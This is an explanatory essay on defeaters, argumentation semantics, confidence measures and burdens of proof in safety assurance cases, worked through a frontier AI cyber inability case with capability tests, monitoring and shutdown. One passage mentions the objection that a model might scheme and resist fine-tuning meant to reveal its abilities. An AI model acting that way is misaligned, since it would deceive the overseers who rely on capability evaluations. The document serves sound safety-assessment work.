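John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, gave objections a much larger part. In eliminative argumentation, an author supports a claim by listing the reasons it might be false and removing them one at a time. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) traces the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that a scientist could establish a theory by refuting every reason to doubt it. Engineers have since applied the method to real systems, including the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage.

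The notation has symbols for claims, evidence and defeaters, and also for inference rules and terminators, which most other diagrams omit. An inference rule states in words why one element supports another, and a terminator marks a place where the author considers the argument finished. The inference rule for the step from E1 to C1 might read "If M failed all 60 attempts, its success rate is under 10%". Writing the rule out makes it easier to find objections, and D1 is then attached to the rule as an undercutting defeater. The terminator "Is OK" marks a rule as true by logic alone, meaning that no undercutting defeater could exist, so the team could not honestly use it here.

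Authors often word a defeater as an exception. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions". The objection begins "Unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs". With this wording, the author has to name a circumstance in which the claim may not hold. D3 would read "Unless people who can mount the attack score under 10%" in this form.

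The method covers only the doubts that somebody has thought of. This limit is visible in an inference rule, under which the claim is true if all the listed doubts are gone. A reviewer can undercut the rule by naming a doubt that is missing from the list.

### Objections with sub-arguments in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 combines a positive argument for the top-level claim with a required search for objections. An objection starts as what Bloomfield and colleagues call a doubt, which can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The reviewer writes it in a red oval and points it at any part of the diagram. Someone must later investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or refine it into a defeater with its own sub-argument underneath.

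Their example concerns an electrician who has installed a new light. The case that the light works has three parts, covering the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and a side-claim that nothing else matters. A defeater attached to the side-claim is that these parts are not enough, supported by a sub-argument that any of them might work now but soon fail. A second defeater counters the sub-argument about the bulb with evidence that the bulb is an LED and will last. The objection still stands for the switch and the wiring, so the author learns that the original case did not cover how long the light would work, and expands it. The company's six-month limit on C0 deals with the same kind of omission.

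The second defeater is useful because it brings in a new fact. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against answering claim A with "not A" and then answering that with "not not A", which in ordinary logic is equivalent to A. They want a lower-level defeater to dispute something specific in the sub-argument above it. If the reviewer supported D1 with logs showing that the software had cut off M's results, the team could dispute the logs. R1 does not dispute anything specific in this way, so in Assurance 2.0 it would count as a repair. The team would add the rerun to the main argument as new evidence for C1 and mark D1 as "addressed", which turns D1 into a comment.

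A defeater can be the exact negation of the claim it targets. Bloomfield and colleagues use this kind of defeater to include eliminative argumentation in their method. For example, the case's author attaches "the light is faulty" to "the light is OK" and then refutes every way in which the light could be faulty. This kind of defeater is a step in the argument, whereas an ordinary defeater is a comment on it.

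Their software also treats every step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater. They considered having reviewers tick the steps they accept, but preferred defeaters, which record why a step is unsound. The drawback is that a step that ten people have examined looks the same as one nobody has read. Reviewers who want to show what they have checked would have to record it elsewhere.

| | GSN version 3 | Eliminative argumentation | Assurance 2.0 |
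|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Goal with a dashed arrow to the link between C1 and E1 | Undercutting defeater of the rule from E1 to C1 | Red oval pointing at the argument between E1 and C1 |
| R1 | Solution with a dashed arrow to D1's own arrow | New evidence under D1 | New evidence under C1, with D1 kept as a comment |
| D2 | Goal with a dashed arrow to R1's arrow | Undercutting defeater of the rule that lets R1 answer D1 | Red oval pointing at the argument between the rerun and C1 |
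| D3 | Goal with a dashed arrow to C2 | Rebutting defeater of C2 | Red oval pointing at C2 |

The three methods can express the same objections, and *CoDefeater* (2024) reports that defeaters have also been integrated into CAE diagrams. In practice, the methods differ mainly in how they handle a reply. In GSN the dispute can stay visible as a thread, with R1 attached to D1 and D2 attached to R1. In Assurance 2.0 the team changes the case itself, which makes the argument cleaner, but a later reader may not understand D1 because the step it attacked has changed. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend adding a description of the original flaw and how the team resolved it. The next section covers how each reply affects the standing of C0.

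### What makes an objection usable

A reviewer can object to any claim with "unless it does not work", but nobody can call that objection false or act on it. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, observes that "anything might be a defeater", since a reviewer can take a safety standard and negate each clause. If the standard requires complete test records, the reviewer writes that the test records may be incomplete. Bloomfield worries that many such objections together hide the important ones, and that someone still has to judge which are likely in the project at hand.

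The author can act on an objection if it has a named target, a reason, a scope, and a statement of what would answer it. The reviewer could write out D1 like this:

- Target: the step from E1 to C1.
- Reason: the supporting software cut off long results, and the logs show M repeating commands whose results it could not see.
- Scope: all 60 attempts in E1. The objection does not concern C2.
- What would answer it: a rerun of the same tasks on M, with software that returns full results, in which the upper bound stays under 10%.

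Gohar and colleagues reach a similar list from a survey of 46 papers, mostly on assurance cases and partly on documentation in neighbouring fields. They derive sixteen criteria for recording a defeater and arrange them on a form that covers who raised it, what it is, when, where and why it applies, and how the developer dealt with it. They argue that nobody can evaluate or rebut a defeater without its reason and underlying assumptions, and cite Rushby for the view that a defeater without a defined scope is not falsifiable. Naming the affected component keeps a team from ignoring a fault or assuming it affects everything. They have tried the form on two case studies but not yet with users, so its practical benefits are still unproven.

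Their criteria cover how the developer has mitigated a problem, but do not require the objector to say beforehand what would satisfy her. D2 shows why this is worth adding. If the reviewer had written only "rerun the tests with better software", without the words "on M", the team could have run them on whichever version was available and believed that it had answered her. Stating the required answer beforehand also protects the team, because she cannot agree to the rerun and then ask for a different test once she has seen the result.

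D3 needs the same care. Suppose each expert attempted 20 tasks and solved one. A person whose true success rate is 10% would solve no more than one task in 20 about 39% of the time, and two such people would both do so about 15% of the time. The result counts against C2 but does not settle it. The reviewer should therefore state how many tasks the experts attempted and add that a longer test in which they scored above 10% would answer her objection.

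A vague doubt is still useful early in a review. An experienced engineer may sense that a step is wrong before she can say why, and Assurance 2.0 lets her mark the step. This records a task that someone must complete before the team can reply.

### When a reviewer needs a counter-case

A counter-case is a reviewer's structured argument that the case does not justify its conclusion. *Assurance 2.0* uses the word more strictly, to mean an assurance case for the negation of the top-level claim. On that definition, the reviewer of model M would have to argue that M can carry out a serious attack, and none of D1, D2 and D3 shows this. Bloomfield and colleagues point to a way of connecting the two senses, which is to make the top-level claim "this argument establishes that the system is safe". The reviewer could then refute the claim by showing that the argument lacks support.

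The manifesto suggests giving the job to a separate team, which might raise objections the developer would not expect. It says that a completely independent team might argue about things irrelevant to the original case. It recommends starting by turning the case around, so that its claims become a source of objections and the objections it has already dealt with become claims. The counter-case can also be much smaller than the case, because the developer has to defend every step while the reviewer needs only one strong defeater. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby still listed counter-cases among the ideas they had yet to evaluate. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats the recommendation, but neither work compares counter-cases with an ordinary list of objections.

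A list is enough only when the author can deal with each objection separately. For M, the answers conflict. The team can answer D1 with the rerun, whose upper bound of 7.7% is below 10%. It can answer D3 by lowering the threshold in both C1 and C2 to 5%, the rate at which the experts succeeded. But the rerun establishes C1 only if the threshold is above 7.7%, and D3 requires a threshold no higher than 5%, so no threshold satisfies both. The original bound of 4.9% would fit under a 5% threshold, but it comes from the test with the weak software.

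In a counter-case, the reviewer groups D1 and D3 under the claim that no threshold satisfies both C1 and C2, and the team has to answer that claim. If D1 and D3 were separate entries in a list, the team might close both without answering it.

A reviewer may also need a counter-case when she objects that the author left something out, because she has to attach an objection to something already in the diagram. Sometimes she can attach it to a side-claim that the parts cover everything, as in the electric light example, but the company's case has no such side-claim. If she thinks the company should have argued from how it trained M and who can switch M off, she has nothing under C0 to attach that objection to. She would do better to set out the argument she expected and show what is missing.

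The counter-case is also open to objections. For example, the team could challenge the counter-case about thresholds by pointing out that 5% is an estimate from two people and 40 attempts, and that the experts might score 12% in a longer test.

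## How open and answered objections change the status of a claim

The review of model M has produced three objections and one reply. Someone must now decide whether C0, the claim that M cannot carry out a serious cyber attack on its own, still stands. This requires reading more than the latest entry, because a reply can be wrong, and an objection to a reply can reinstate an earlier objection. The standard way to trace these effects comes from a framework that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995.

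### Working out which statements stand

Dung reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. A simple procedure then sorts them without looking at what they mean. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* describes it in words, and it comes down to four steps:

1. Mark every argument as undecided.
2. Accept each argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers have all been rejected.
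3. Reject each argument that an accepted argument attacks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

That 2026 technical report calls the result the grounded labelling. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) defines it as the labelling that accepts the fewest arguments while following the rules.

Dung's frameworks represent attacks but not support, so the company needs another way to show that C0 depends on C1 and C2. The usual solution is to let each claim stand for the whole argument beneath it. An objection to any part of the argument then attacks every claim that depends on that part. D1, the objection that the testers used weak supporting software, attacks C1 and therefore C0. D3, the objection that two capable human experts scored under 10% on the proxy tasks, attacks C2 and therefore C0. R1, the rerun with better software, attacks D1. D2, the objection that the rerun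 used an earlier version of the model, attacks R1.

Nobody has attacked D2 or D3, so the procedure accepts both. It then rejects R1 because of D2, and C2 and C0 because of D3. R1 was the only attack on D1, so on the next pass the procedure accepts D1 and rejects C1. Logicians say that D2 has "reinstated" D1. The team thought it had dealt with the weak software, but the original objection is now as strong as before the rerun.

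The team therefore reruns the 60 tasks, this time on M itself and with the better software. M succeeds on one task, which gives the same upper bound as before, about 7.7%. This result, R2, meets the condition that the reviewer wrote into D1, so it attacks D1, and C1 stands again.

| | After R1 | After D2 and D3 | After R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 (weak software) | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
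| R1 (rerun on earlier version) | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| D2 (wrong version) | | Accepted | Accepted |
| R2 (rerun on M) | | | Accepted |
| D3 (experts scored under 10%) | | Accepted | Accepted |
| C1 | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| C2 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| C0 | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

D2 remains accepted at the end because the first rerun did use the wrong version, but it no longer matters because C1 no longer depends on that rerun. D3 still blocks C0. Calling C0 "rejected" means only that the company's argument for it has failed. M may be unable to attack anyone, but the case gives no good reason to believe that it is.

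In some disputes, the procedure can accept neither side's argument. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) gives an example in which two arguments attack each other. Neither can be accepted until the other is rejected, so both stay undecided. This could happen if the team answers D3 by saying that C2 concerns only AI systems, and the reviewer insists that D3 refutes that answer. If neither side has any other argument, D3 and the answer attack each other, and C2 and C0 become undecided.

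Other versions of the procedure would let a reader pick either side of such a dispute. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) notes that the grounded labelling leaves the most arguments undecided. That caution suits a safety case, because the developer shouldn't benefit from an unresolved dispute.

The procedure treats every objection as equally strong, which is an obvious weakness. An unanswered "unless it does not work" would defeat C0 just as D3 does, so somebody has to remove such objections first.

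### What an open objection does in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 reaches similar results with different labels. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a claim becomes false if an objection that is its exact negation turns out to be right. If any other objection turns out to be right, the claim becomes unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top of the case.

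An unresolved objection has the same effect. If the team looks into D3 and can neither confirm nor refute it, C2 and C0 remain unsupported. This puts pressure on the team to investigate, since it can't treat C0 as supported while D3 is open.

### Three ways to deal with D3

The company can answer D3, narrow its claim, or accept the doubt and say so.

To answer D3, the team could give the experts a longer test, such as 100 tasks each. An expert whose true success rate was 10% would solve 16 or more only about 4% of the time, so a score of 16 would be good evidence that the expert's rate is above 10%. If both experts score at least 16, D3 no longer holds, and C2 and C0 are reinstated. This removes the counterexample but doesn't prove C2.

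Narrowing the claim means giving up the part that D3 refutes. Suppose the experts would need several weeks for a real attack, while each proxy task takes an hour. The team could limit C0 to attacks that M can complete within a day, and C2 to systems that can attack that quickly. The two experts would no longer be counterexamples. But the company would have to stop M from working for longer than a day, and add a claim that this limit works. If staff could still use M as before, the case would be sound but would no longer cover what they are doing.

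The remaining option is to record D3 as a residual doubt, an objection that the team has not fully answered but whose risk someone has assessed and accepted. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) allows this only when the team has shown that the doubt poses negligible risk. The assessment covers how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, and how often the problem occurs. For example, tens of minor warnings from a code-checking tool may deserve a different decision from hundreds.

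D3 does not meet this condition. Only C2 connects the test results to C0, and if C2 is false, M might be able to take control of another organisation's network. The company's managers could still decide to deploy M, but they could not honestly describe D3 as a minor doubt in an otherwise sound case.

Even a doubt that looks minor needs checking, because the team can only find out whether it matters by doing the calculation. Suppose the log of one attempt in R2 is missing its last lines, so nobody can tell whether M succeeded. If it did, M succeeded twice in 60 attempts, and the upper bound rises from 7.7% to about 10.1%. R2 would then no longer establish C1.

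Assurance 2.0 doesn't say how to carry out the risk assessment, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a situation where this is a serious problem. The cyber template relies on monitoring to deal with novel attacks, and a reviewer doubts that monitoring will detect them in time. To accept this doubt, the developer must estimate how likely and how harmful an undetected attack would be, but it chose monitoring because it could not make that estimate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society or the system could recover from such an attack, though they do not develop the argument.

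### Indefeasible confidence

Assurance 2.0 aims for a case that is "indefeasible", a term from the philosophy of knowledge. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses it for a case whose authors have considered and countered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. Some identified doubts may remain if the authors are confident that they would not change the decision. A team can also use this definition to decide when to stop looking for objections.

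This standard is demanding, and it is hard to know when a team has met it, because the team has to be confident about objections it has not thought of. In a 2025 talk, Bloomfield tried to estimate the number of such objections with a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag and release them, then see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. In the same way, if two reviewers each list 20 doubts and ten appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, of which the reviewers have found 30.

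Bloomfield applied this method to lists of doubts that two language models had written about the same project. The combined list had about 40 doubts, which suggested a total of about 70. He called the figures "not meaningful" but thought they hinted at an approach. The method assumes that the lists are independent, and he pointed out that they may not be if the models have similar training data. If the models tend to find the same doubts, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

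### Counting the doubts that remain

Numbers appeal to anyone who has to decide about a system, because "C0 is unsupported" doesn't show how far the case is from being good enough. The simplest number comes from eliminative argumentation, in which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified.

After R2, the team has removed D1 but not D3, so the score is one out of two. (D2 concerned a rerun that the case no longer uses.) A second reviewer then points out that the testers gave M the same poorly written prompt in every attempt. This is a new doubt, D4, and the score falls to one out of three, even though M has not changed.

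The lower score makes some sense, because the team has learned that its evidence was weaker than it thought and should be less confident. But comparing scores between cases can mislead, since a case that ten people have examined closely may score lower than one that a single person has skimmed. A team can also raise its score by listing easy doubts. If it adds eight trivial doubts and answers them all, its score rises from one out of three to nine out of eleven, even though D3 and D4 are still open.

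It's also unclear how much confidence a team should gain when it removes a doubt. Answering D1 might only restore people's earlier confidence in C1, or it might make them more confident than before because C1 has survived a serious challenge. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* leaves this question open.

### Measuring what a piece of evidence adds

A confirmation measure deals with one piece of evidence at a time. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby give a version named after the statistician I. J. Good:

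log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Here P(E | C) is the probability of evidence E if claim C is true. With logarithms to base 10, a value of 2 means the evidence is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A value of zero means the evidence makes no difference, and a negative value means it counts against the claim.

In R2, M succeeded once in 60 attempts. To apply the formula, the team has to say what M's success rate would be if C1 is true and if C1 is false. Suppose it would be 2% if C1 is true and 15% if C1 is false. The probability of exactly one success in 60 is 60p(1 − p)^59, which is about 0.36 for a rate of 2% and 0.0006 for a rate of 15%. The first probability is about 590 times the second, so the measure is log 590, or about 2.8.

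The original test scores much lower on this measure. If the weak software made M fail nearly every task regardless of its ability, the team might put the probability of 60 failures at 0.95 if C1 is true and 0.90 if it is false, which gives a measure of only 0.02. Because of D1, a result that looked strong is almost no evidence for C1.

The value for R2 also depends heavily on how often the team assumes M would succeed if C1 were false. Changing that assumption from 15% to 11% lowers the value from 2.8 to 1.7. Both rates are consistent with C1 being false, and the team cannot use the test to choose between them.

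Such a measure is useful because the probability of a claim given the evidence may be high only because people already believed the claim. If the team was 95% sure of C1 before a test and 96% sure afterwards, its confidence is high but the test contributed very little. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adds that a second piece of evidence is most useful when it would be surprising given the first alone, but expected if the claim is true. Running the same 60 tasks a third time would therefore add less than having outside experts try a different method of getting M through them.

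In Assurance 2.0, once the evidence for a claim passes a threshold, the claim counts as true in the rest of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby do not set the threshold, which presumably has to depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The threshold is therefore part of the standard of proof, which the formula cannot supply.

### A cyber case with numbers on every claim

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to combine confidence in the parts of a case into a figure for the whole. Suppose the team has answered D3 and is again 90% sure of C1 and 80% sure of C2. The product method assumes that the claims are independent and multiplies the figures, which gives 72% for C0. The sum-of-doubts method adds the doubts, 10% and 20%, and subtracts the total from 100%. This gives a lower limit of 70%, which holds even if the claims are not independent.

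*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied both methods to part of the cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues had expanded for the purpose. They examined the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This claim rested on three smaller ones: that monitoring would detect the attack within one day, that staff would revise the safety case within five days, and that the developer would shut the system down within one more day. Each smaller claim had its own evidence and side-claim, and a further side-claim stated that the three activities would follow one another without delay.

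The seven components had illustrative confidence values between 60% and 90%. The product method gave about 17% confidence in the whole claim. The sum-of-doubts method gave zero because the doubts added up to more than 100%. Under either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% for this small fragment. A complete safety case has many more components, and 95% may not be enough where the possible harm is catastrophic.

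To get the input figures, the study tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Instead of people, it used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 professional roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. In calculating the final figure, the study gave more weight to instances whose answers had stayed consistent.

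Barrett, Fox and colleagues first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had known answers but had appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasters', meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The panel then estimated how likely eight objections to the cyber template were to hold up. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and resist the fine-tuning meant to bring out its abilities. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were between four and seven percentage points.

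The estimates are repeatable, which was one of the study's aims, but that is little evidence that they are right. Fifty instances of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, whatever roles they play. The panel also gave seven very different objections nearly the same score, which suggests that it could not distinguish between them very well. A good result on general forecasting questions is limited evidence that the panel can judge objections to a safety case.

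The study gives several reasons why quantification was hard. Some of the claims concern future decisions, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline. The smaller claims are not independent, because the same budget and staff may support both monitoring and shutdown. The calculated confidence also falls when a careful author adds a claim that a careless author would have left unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand, but that brings back the subjective judgment that the calculation was meant to control.

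Barrett, Fox and colleagues found the numbers more useful for deciding what to investigate first. In their example, refuting the objection about slow detection would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one about executives would raise it only to 20%. They combined these gains with the probability that each objection would hold up and the effort of investigating it, and ranked slow detection first. In slides on Assurance 2.0, NCC Group (2024) similarly says the figures are meant to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict".

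### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The best-known criticism of confidence formulas is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), in which two NASA researchers examined twelve techniques. Most used either Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one statement depends on others, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates disbelief in a claim from lack of evidence about it. The researchers reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them slightly to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve.

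Graydon and Holloway give the example of a system with 21 hazards. When good evidence shows that engineers have dealt with each hazard, the technique gives the safety claim a score of 0.801 for how well the evidence supports it. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggests the engineers have not eliminated it, and the score fell only to 0.765. The good evidence about the other 20 hazards masked the evidence that this one remained, although a single uncontrolled hazard may be enough to cause an accident.

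They then described the first 19 hazards as one large hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079. Engineers have some freedom in how they divide up hazards, so a decision-maker can learn very little from a figure that depends so heavily on the division. The eliminative count has the same weakness, because a reviewer can write D3 as one doubt or as two, one for each expert.

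Graydon and Holloway tested another technique by lowering one input, the confidence that the engineers had found all the hazards, from 99.9% to 0.1%. The calculated confidence that the system was safe fell from 90% to 86%. Nobody who thought the list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete should be that confident in the system's safety.

Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint is that the proposers had hardly tested their techniques. Most papers showed one example with a plausible result. The two exceptions were an experiment with 31 master's students, which used the same data to set up the technique and to assess it, and a survey that asked 21 safety experts what they thought of another technique. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such figures to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong evidence that the figures are trustworthy.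 Practitioners seem to share their doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a set of 19 interviews in which 13 people had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not apply to their method, because in Assurance 2.0 people examine the logic of the case and deal with objections before anyone calculates a number. This is a good answer to the example with the hidden evidence. Strong evidence that a hazard is still present would be an objection, and the safety claim would be unsupported until the team had dealt with it, however good the evidence about the other 20 hazards was.

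The effect of how engineers divide up hazards is harder to deal with. Under the product method, 20 hazards at 95% confidence each give a total confidence of 36%, while one combined hazard at 95% gives 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending the product and sum-of-doubts methods for general use, partly because the results hardly depend on how the argument is built. In their new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several parts. If two parts address the same concern in different ways, such as by testing and mathematically analysing the same software, confidence in the claim can be higher than in either part.

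They also defend the use of numbers in general, but admit that numbers can mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a percentage would have made the disagreement visible. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, however, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low, while engineers had serious concerns that they had not quantified.

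Avoiding known counterexamples doesn't show that a method works. Graydon and Holloway suggested more direct tests. Different people who apply the method to the same argument should get similar scores, and different but acceptable arguments for the same system should not get very different scores. Over time, systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. This last test would be especially difficult for frontier AI, where developers replace models quickly and there are few published cases to compare.

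Rough confidence figures can still be useful for comparing options within one case. More testing might raise the company's confidence in C1 from 90% to 99%, which would raise C0 from 72% to 79% under the product method. Better evidence that the proxy tasks predict real attacks might instead raise C2 from 80% to 95%, which would raise C0 to about 86%. These figures are not reliable enough to justify deploying M, but they suggest that the team should work on C2 before running the same tasks again.

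## Who has to prove what

The burden of proof is the duty to support a point or lose it, and the standard of proof is how strong that support has to be. Some disputes in a review end with the evidence evenly balanced, or with no evidence on either side, and the burden of proof then determines who loses. Suppose the team says the software it used to test M was good enough, the reviewer disagrees, and neither has any evidence. C1 fails if the team has the burden of proof and stands if the reviewer has it. Courts have long had rules about the burden and standard of proof, and most of the theory a safety reviewer can borrow comes from work on trials.

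### Three kinds of burden

Prakken and Sartor (2009), in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish three burdens:

- The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point. A party that offers none loses the point at once.
- The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge or jury is still in doubt after hearing everything.
- The tactical burden falls on whoever would probably lose if the argument stopped now.

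The law assigns production and persuasion. The tactical burden depends on how the argument is going, so it can change sides many times.

In a murder trial, the prosecution must produce evidence of a killing and of intent. It doesn't have to anticipate every possible excuse, so a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it. The prosecution must then persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence. In civil cases, the person who raises a defence usually has to produce the evidence and also persuade the court. For example, a woman who says that she was insane when she accepted a contract loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

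In the review of M, the company has the burden of persuasion for C0, and it meets the burden of production for C1 with E1, the 60 failed attempts. D1, the objection about weak software, then shifts the tactical burden to the company, and R2, the rerun on M itself, shifts it back to the reviewer. The company has the tactical burden on C2 because of D3, the objection that two capable human experts scored under 10%.

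It is less obvious who has the burden of persuasion on D3. Under the contract rule, the reviewer would have to persuade the decision-maker that the experts' scores make C2 false. Under the murder rule, she would only have to produce the scores, and the company would then have to persuade the decision-maker that C2 is still true. If each expert attempted only 20 tasks, the scores are weak evidence, so the company might win under the contract rule but lose under the murder rule.

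Prakken and Sartor point out that someone who claims an exception to a legal rule in a civil case has the burdens of production and persuasion, while someone who claims an exception to a common-sense generalisation has only a tactical burden. For example, people usually believe two witnesses who agree, and the other side needs only to raise enough doubt about their credibility. C2 is a generalisation about what capable systems can do, and the company relies on it to prove C0. By this reasoning, the reviewer has to make the decision-maker doubt C2, but doesn't have to prove it false.

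Gordon and Walton's *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens* adds a burden of questioning, under which a party that fails to contest a claim concedes it. This rule is reasonable in a trial, where each side has a lawyer with a strong interest in objecting. It is riskier in a safety review, because a reviewer who says nothing about a claim may have run out of time or never seen the test logs.

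### Premises that hold until someone asks

In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) built these ideas into a formal model and a computer program. The model sorts an argument's premises by who has to support them. The person making the argument must always support an ordinary premise, but has to support an assumption only if somebody questions it. An exception defeats the argument, but the objector has to show that it applies.

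Before Carneades, theorists disagreed about whether asking a critical question is enough to defeat an argument. Some held that the argument is defeated until its author answers, and others that the questioner must first offer some evidence. In Carneades, the first rule applies to questions about assumptions and the second to questions about exceptions.

For D1, the company argues from E1 to C1, and the disputed point is whether the testing software let M see the results of its commands. Suppose the company has offered no evidence about the software. The table shows what happens to C1 under each treatment of the disputed point.

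| Treatment of the software's adequacy | Nobody mentions it | The reviewer asks about it | The reviewer produces logs showing cut-off results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | C1 fails | C1 fails | C1 fails |
| Assumption | C1 stands | C1 fails | C1 fails |
| Inadequacy as an exception | C1 stands | C1 stands | C1 fails |

The reviewer supported D1 with logs, so it succeeds under every treatment of the software. If the company had refused to show her the logs, she could only have asked a question, and the result would have depended on the treatment. Gordon and colleagues want the burden of production to fall on the party with better access to the evidence, which for the testing software is plainly the company.

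They also discuss arguments from expert opinion. The company makes one when it cites E2, the security experts' judgement, in support of C2. The ordinary premises are that the source is an expert in the right field and that the expert actually said so. They treat it as an assumption that the opinion rests on evidence, so the reviewer can ask what the security experts based their judgement on, and the team must answer. But they treat an expert's unreliability, or disagreement with other experts, as an exception, because it is easier to find one instance of either than to prove there has never been one. A reviewer who thinks that other experts would reject C2 has to find some who do.

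### How strong the support must be

Carneades also gives each statement a standard of proof. An argument is defensible if all its premises hold. The weakest standard, scintilla of evidence, requires one defensible argument for the statement. The best-argument standard also requires that argument to take priority over every defensible argument against the statement. Dialectical validity, the strictest of the three, allows no defensible argument against the statement.

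D3 is a direct argument against C2, so these standards produce different results. The table includes a reversed form of the best-argument standard, which Gordon and colleagues use for self-defence in a murder trial. Under that form, the claim stands unless the argument against it is stronger, so the objector has the burden of persuasion.

| Standard for C2 | D3 is weaker than the experts' judgement | They are equal, or nobody has ranked them | D3 is stronger |
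|---|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | C2 stands | C2 stands | C2 stands |
| Reviewer must persuade | C2 stands | C2 stands | C2 fails |
| Company must persuade (best argument) | C2 stands | C2 fails | C2 fails |
| Dialectical validity | C2 fails | C2 fails | C2 fails |

The burden of persuasion matters in the middle column. The evidence and everyone's opinion of it are the same in both middle rows, but the company can rely on C2 in only one of them. Gordon and colleagues mention O. J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder but later lost a civil case about the same killings.

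A burden on the objector can also defeat her objection when the evidence on one of its premises is evenly balanced. D3 depends on the two experts being able to mount a serious attack. Suppose their professional record supports this premise, but neither has attacked a real network, and the two considerations weigh equally. If the reviewer has to prove the premise under the best-argument standard, it fails, and so does D3. C2 then stands as if nobody had ever tested the experts. The labelling procedure in the previous section would instead leave the dispute undecided, and C2 would be in doubt too.

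Some logicians find this result counterintuitive and think such an argument should keep some of its force, like a "zombie". Gordon and colleagues reply that the party with the burden has lost that part of the dispute. This makes sense for a trial, which has to end in a verdict, but in a safety review it would mean ignoring an objection that has an even chance of being right. The company could avoid this by requiring only a scintilla of evidence for the premises of an objection, while holding its own claims to a higher standard.

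Gordon and Walton later defined standards closer to those that courts use. A decision-maker gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. If S is the weight of the strongest argument for a claim, and O is the weight of the strongest argument against it, the standards are:

- preponderance of the evidence: S > O
- clear and convincing evidence: also S > α and S − O > β
- beyond reasonable doubt: also O < γ

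They leave the thresholds α, β and γ to the rules of each kind of proceeding. Suppose the council deciding on M sets them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It gives the experts' judgement in favour of C2 a weight of 0.6 and D3 a weight of 0.5. C2 meets the preponderance standard, but the difference of 0.1 is too small for clear and convincing evidence. The company then finds better support for C2, and S rises to 0.9, which makes the difference large enough at 0.4. But C2 still doesn't meet the standard of reasonable doubt, because O is still 0.5 and more support for C2 can't lower it. The company has to weaken D3, for example by giving the two experts a longer test.

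Assurance 2.0's aim of "indefeasible" confidence is closest to this last standard, since both limit how much doubt may remain however good the supporting evidence is. An important difference is that Gordon and Walton count only the strongest argument on each side, to avoid adding up arguments that may overlap. Ten separate doubts with a weight of 0.15 each would therefore meet the requirement that O be under 0.2, though together they might worry a safety engineer a great deal. Gordon and Walton also reject any reading of their standards as probabilities, so a weight of 0.9 for C2 doesn't mean that C2 is 90% likely to be true.

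### Review as a game with rules

Carneades evaluates the state of an argument but has no rules for who may speak or when. A dialogue game adds these rules by specifying which moves each participant may make, what each move commits them to, and which replies are allowed. Yuan, Kelly and Xu designed a dialogue game for safety cases and built software to run it (*Computer-assisted safety argument review*, 2015).

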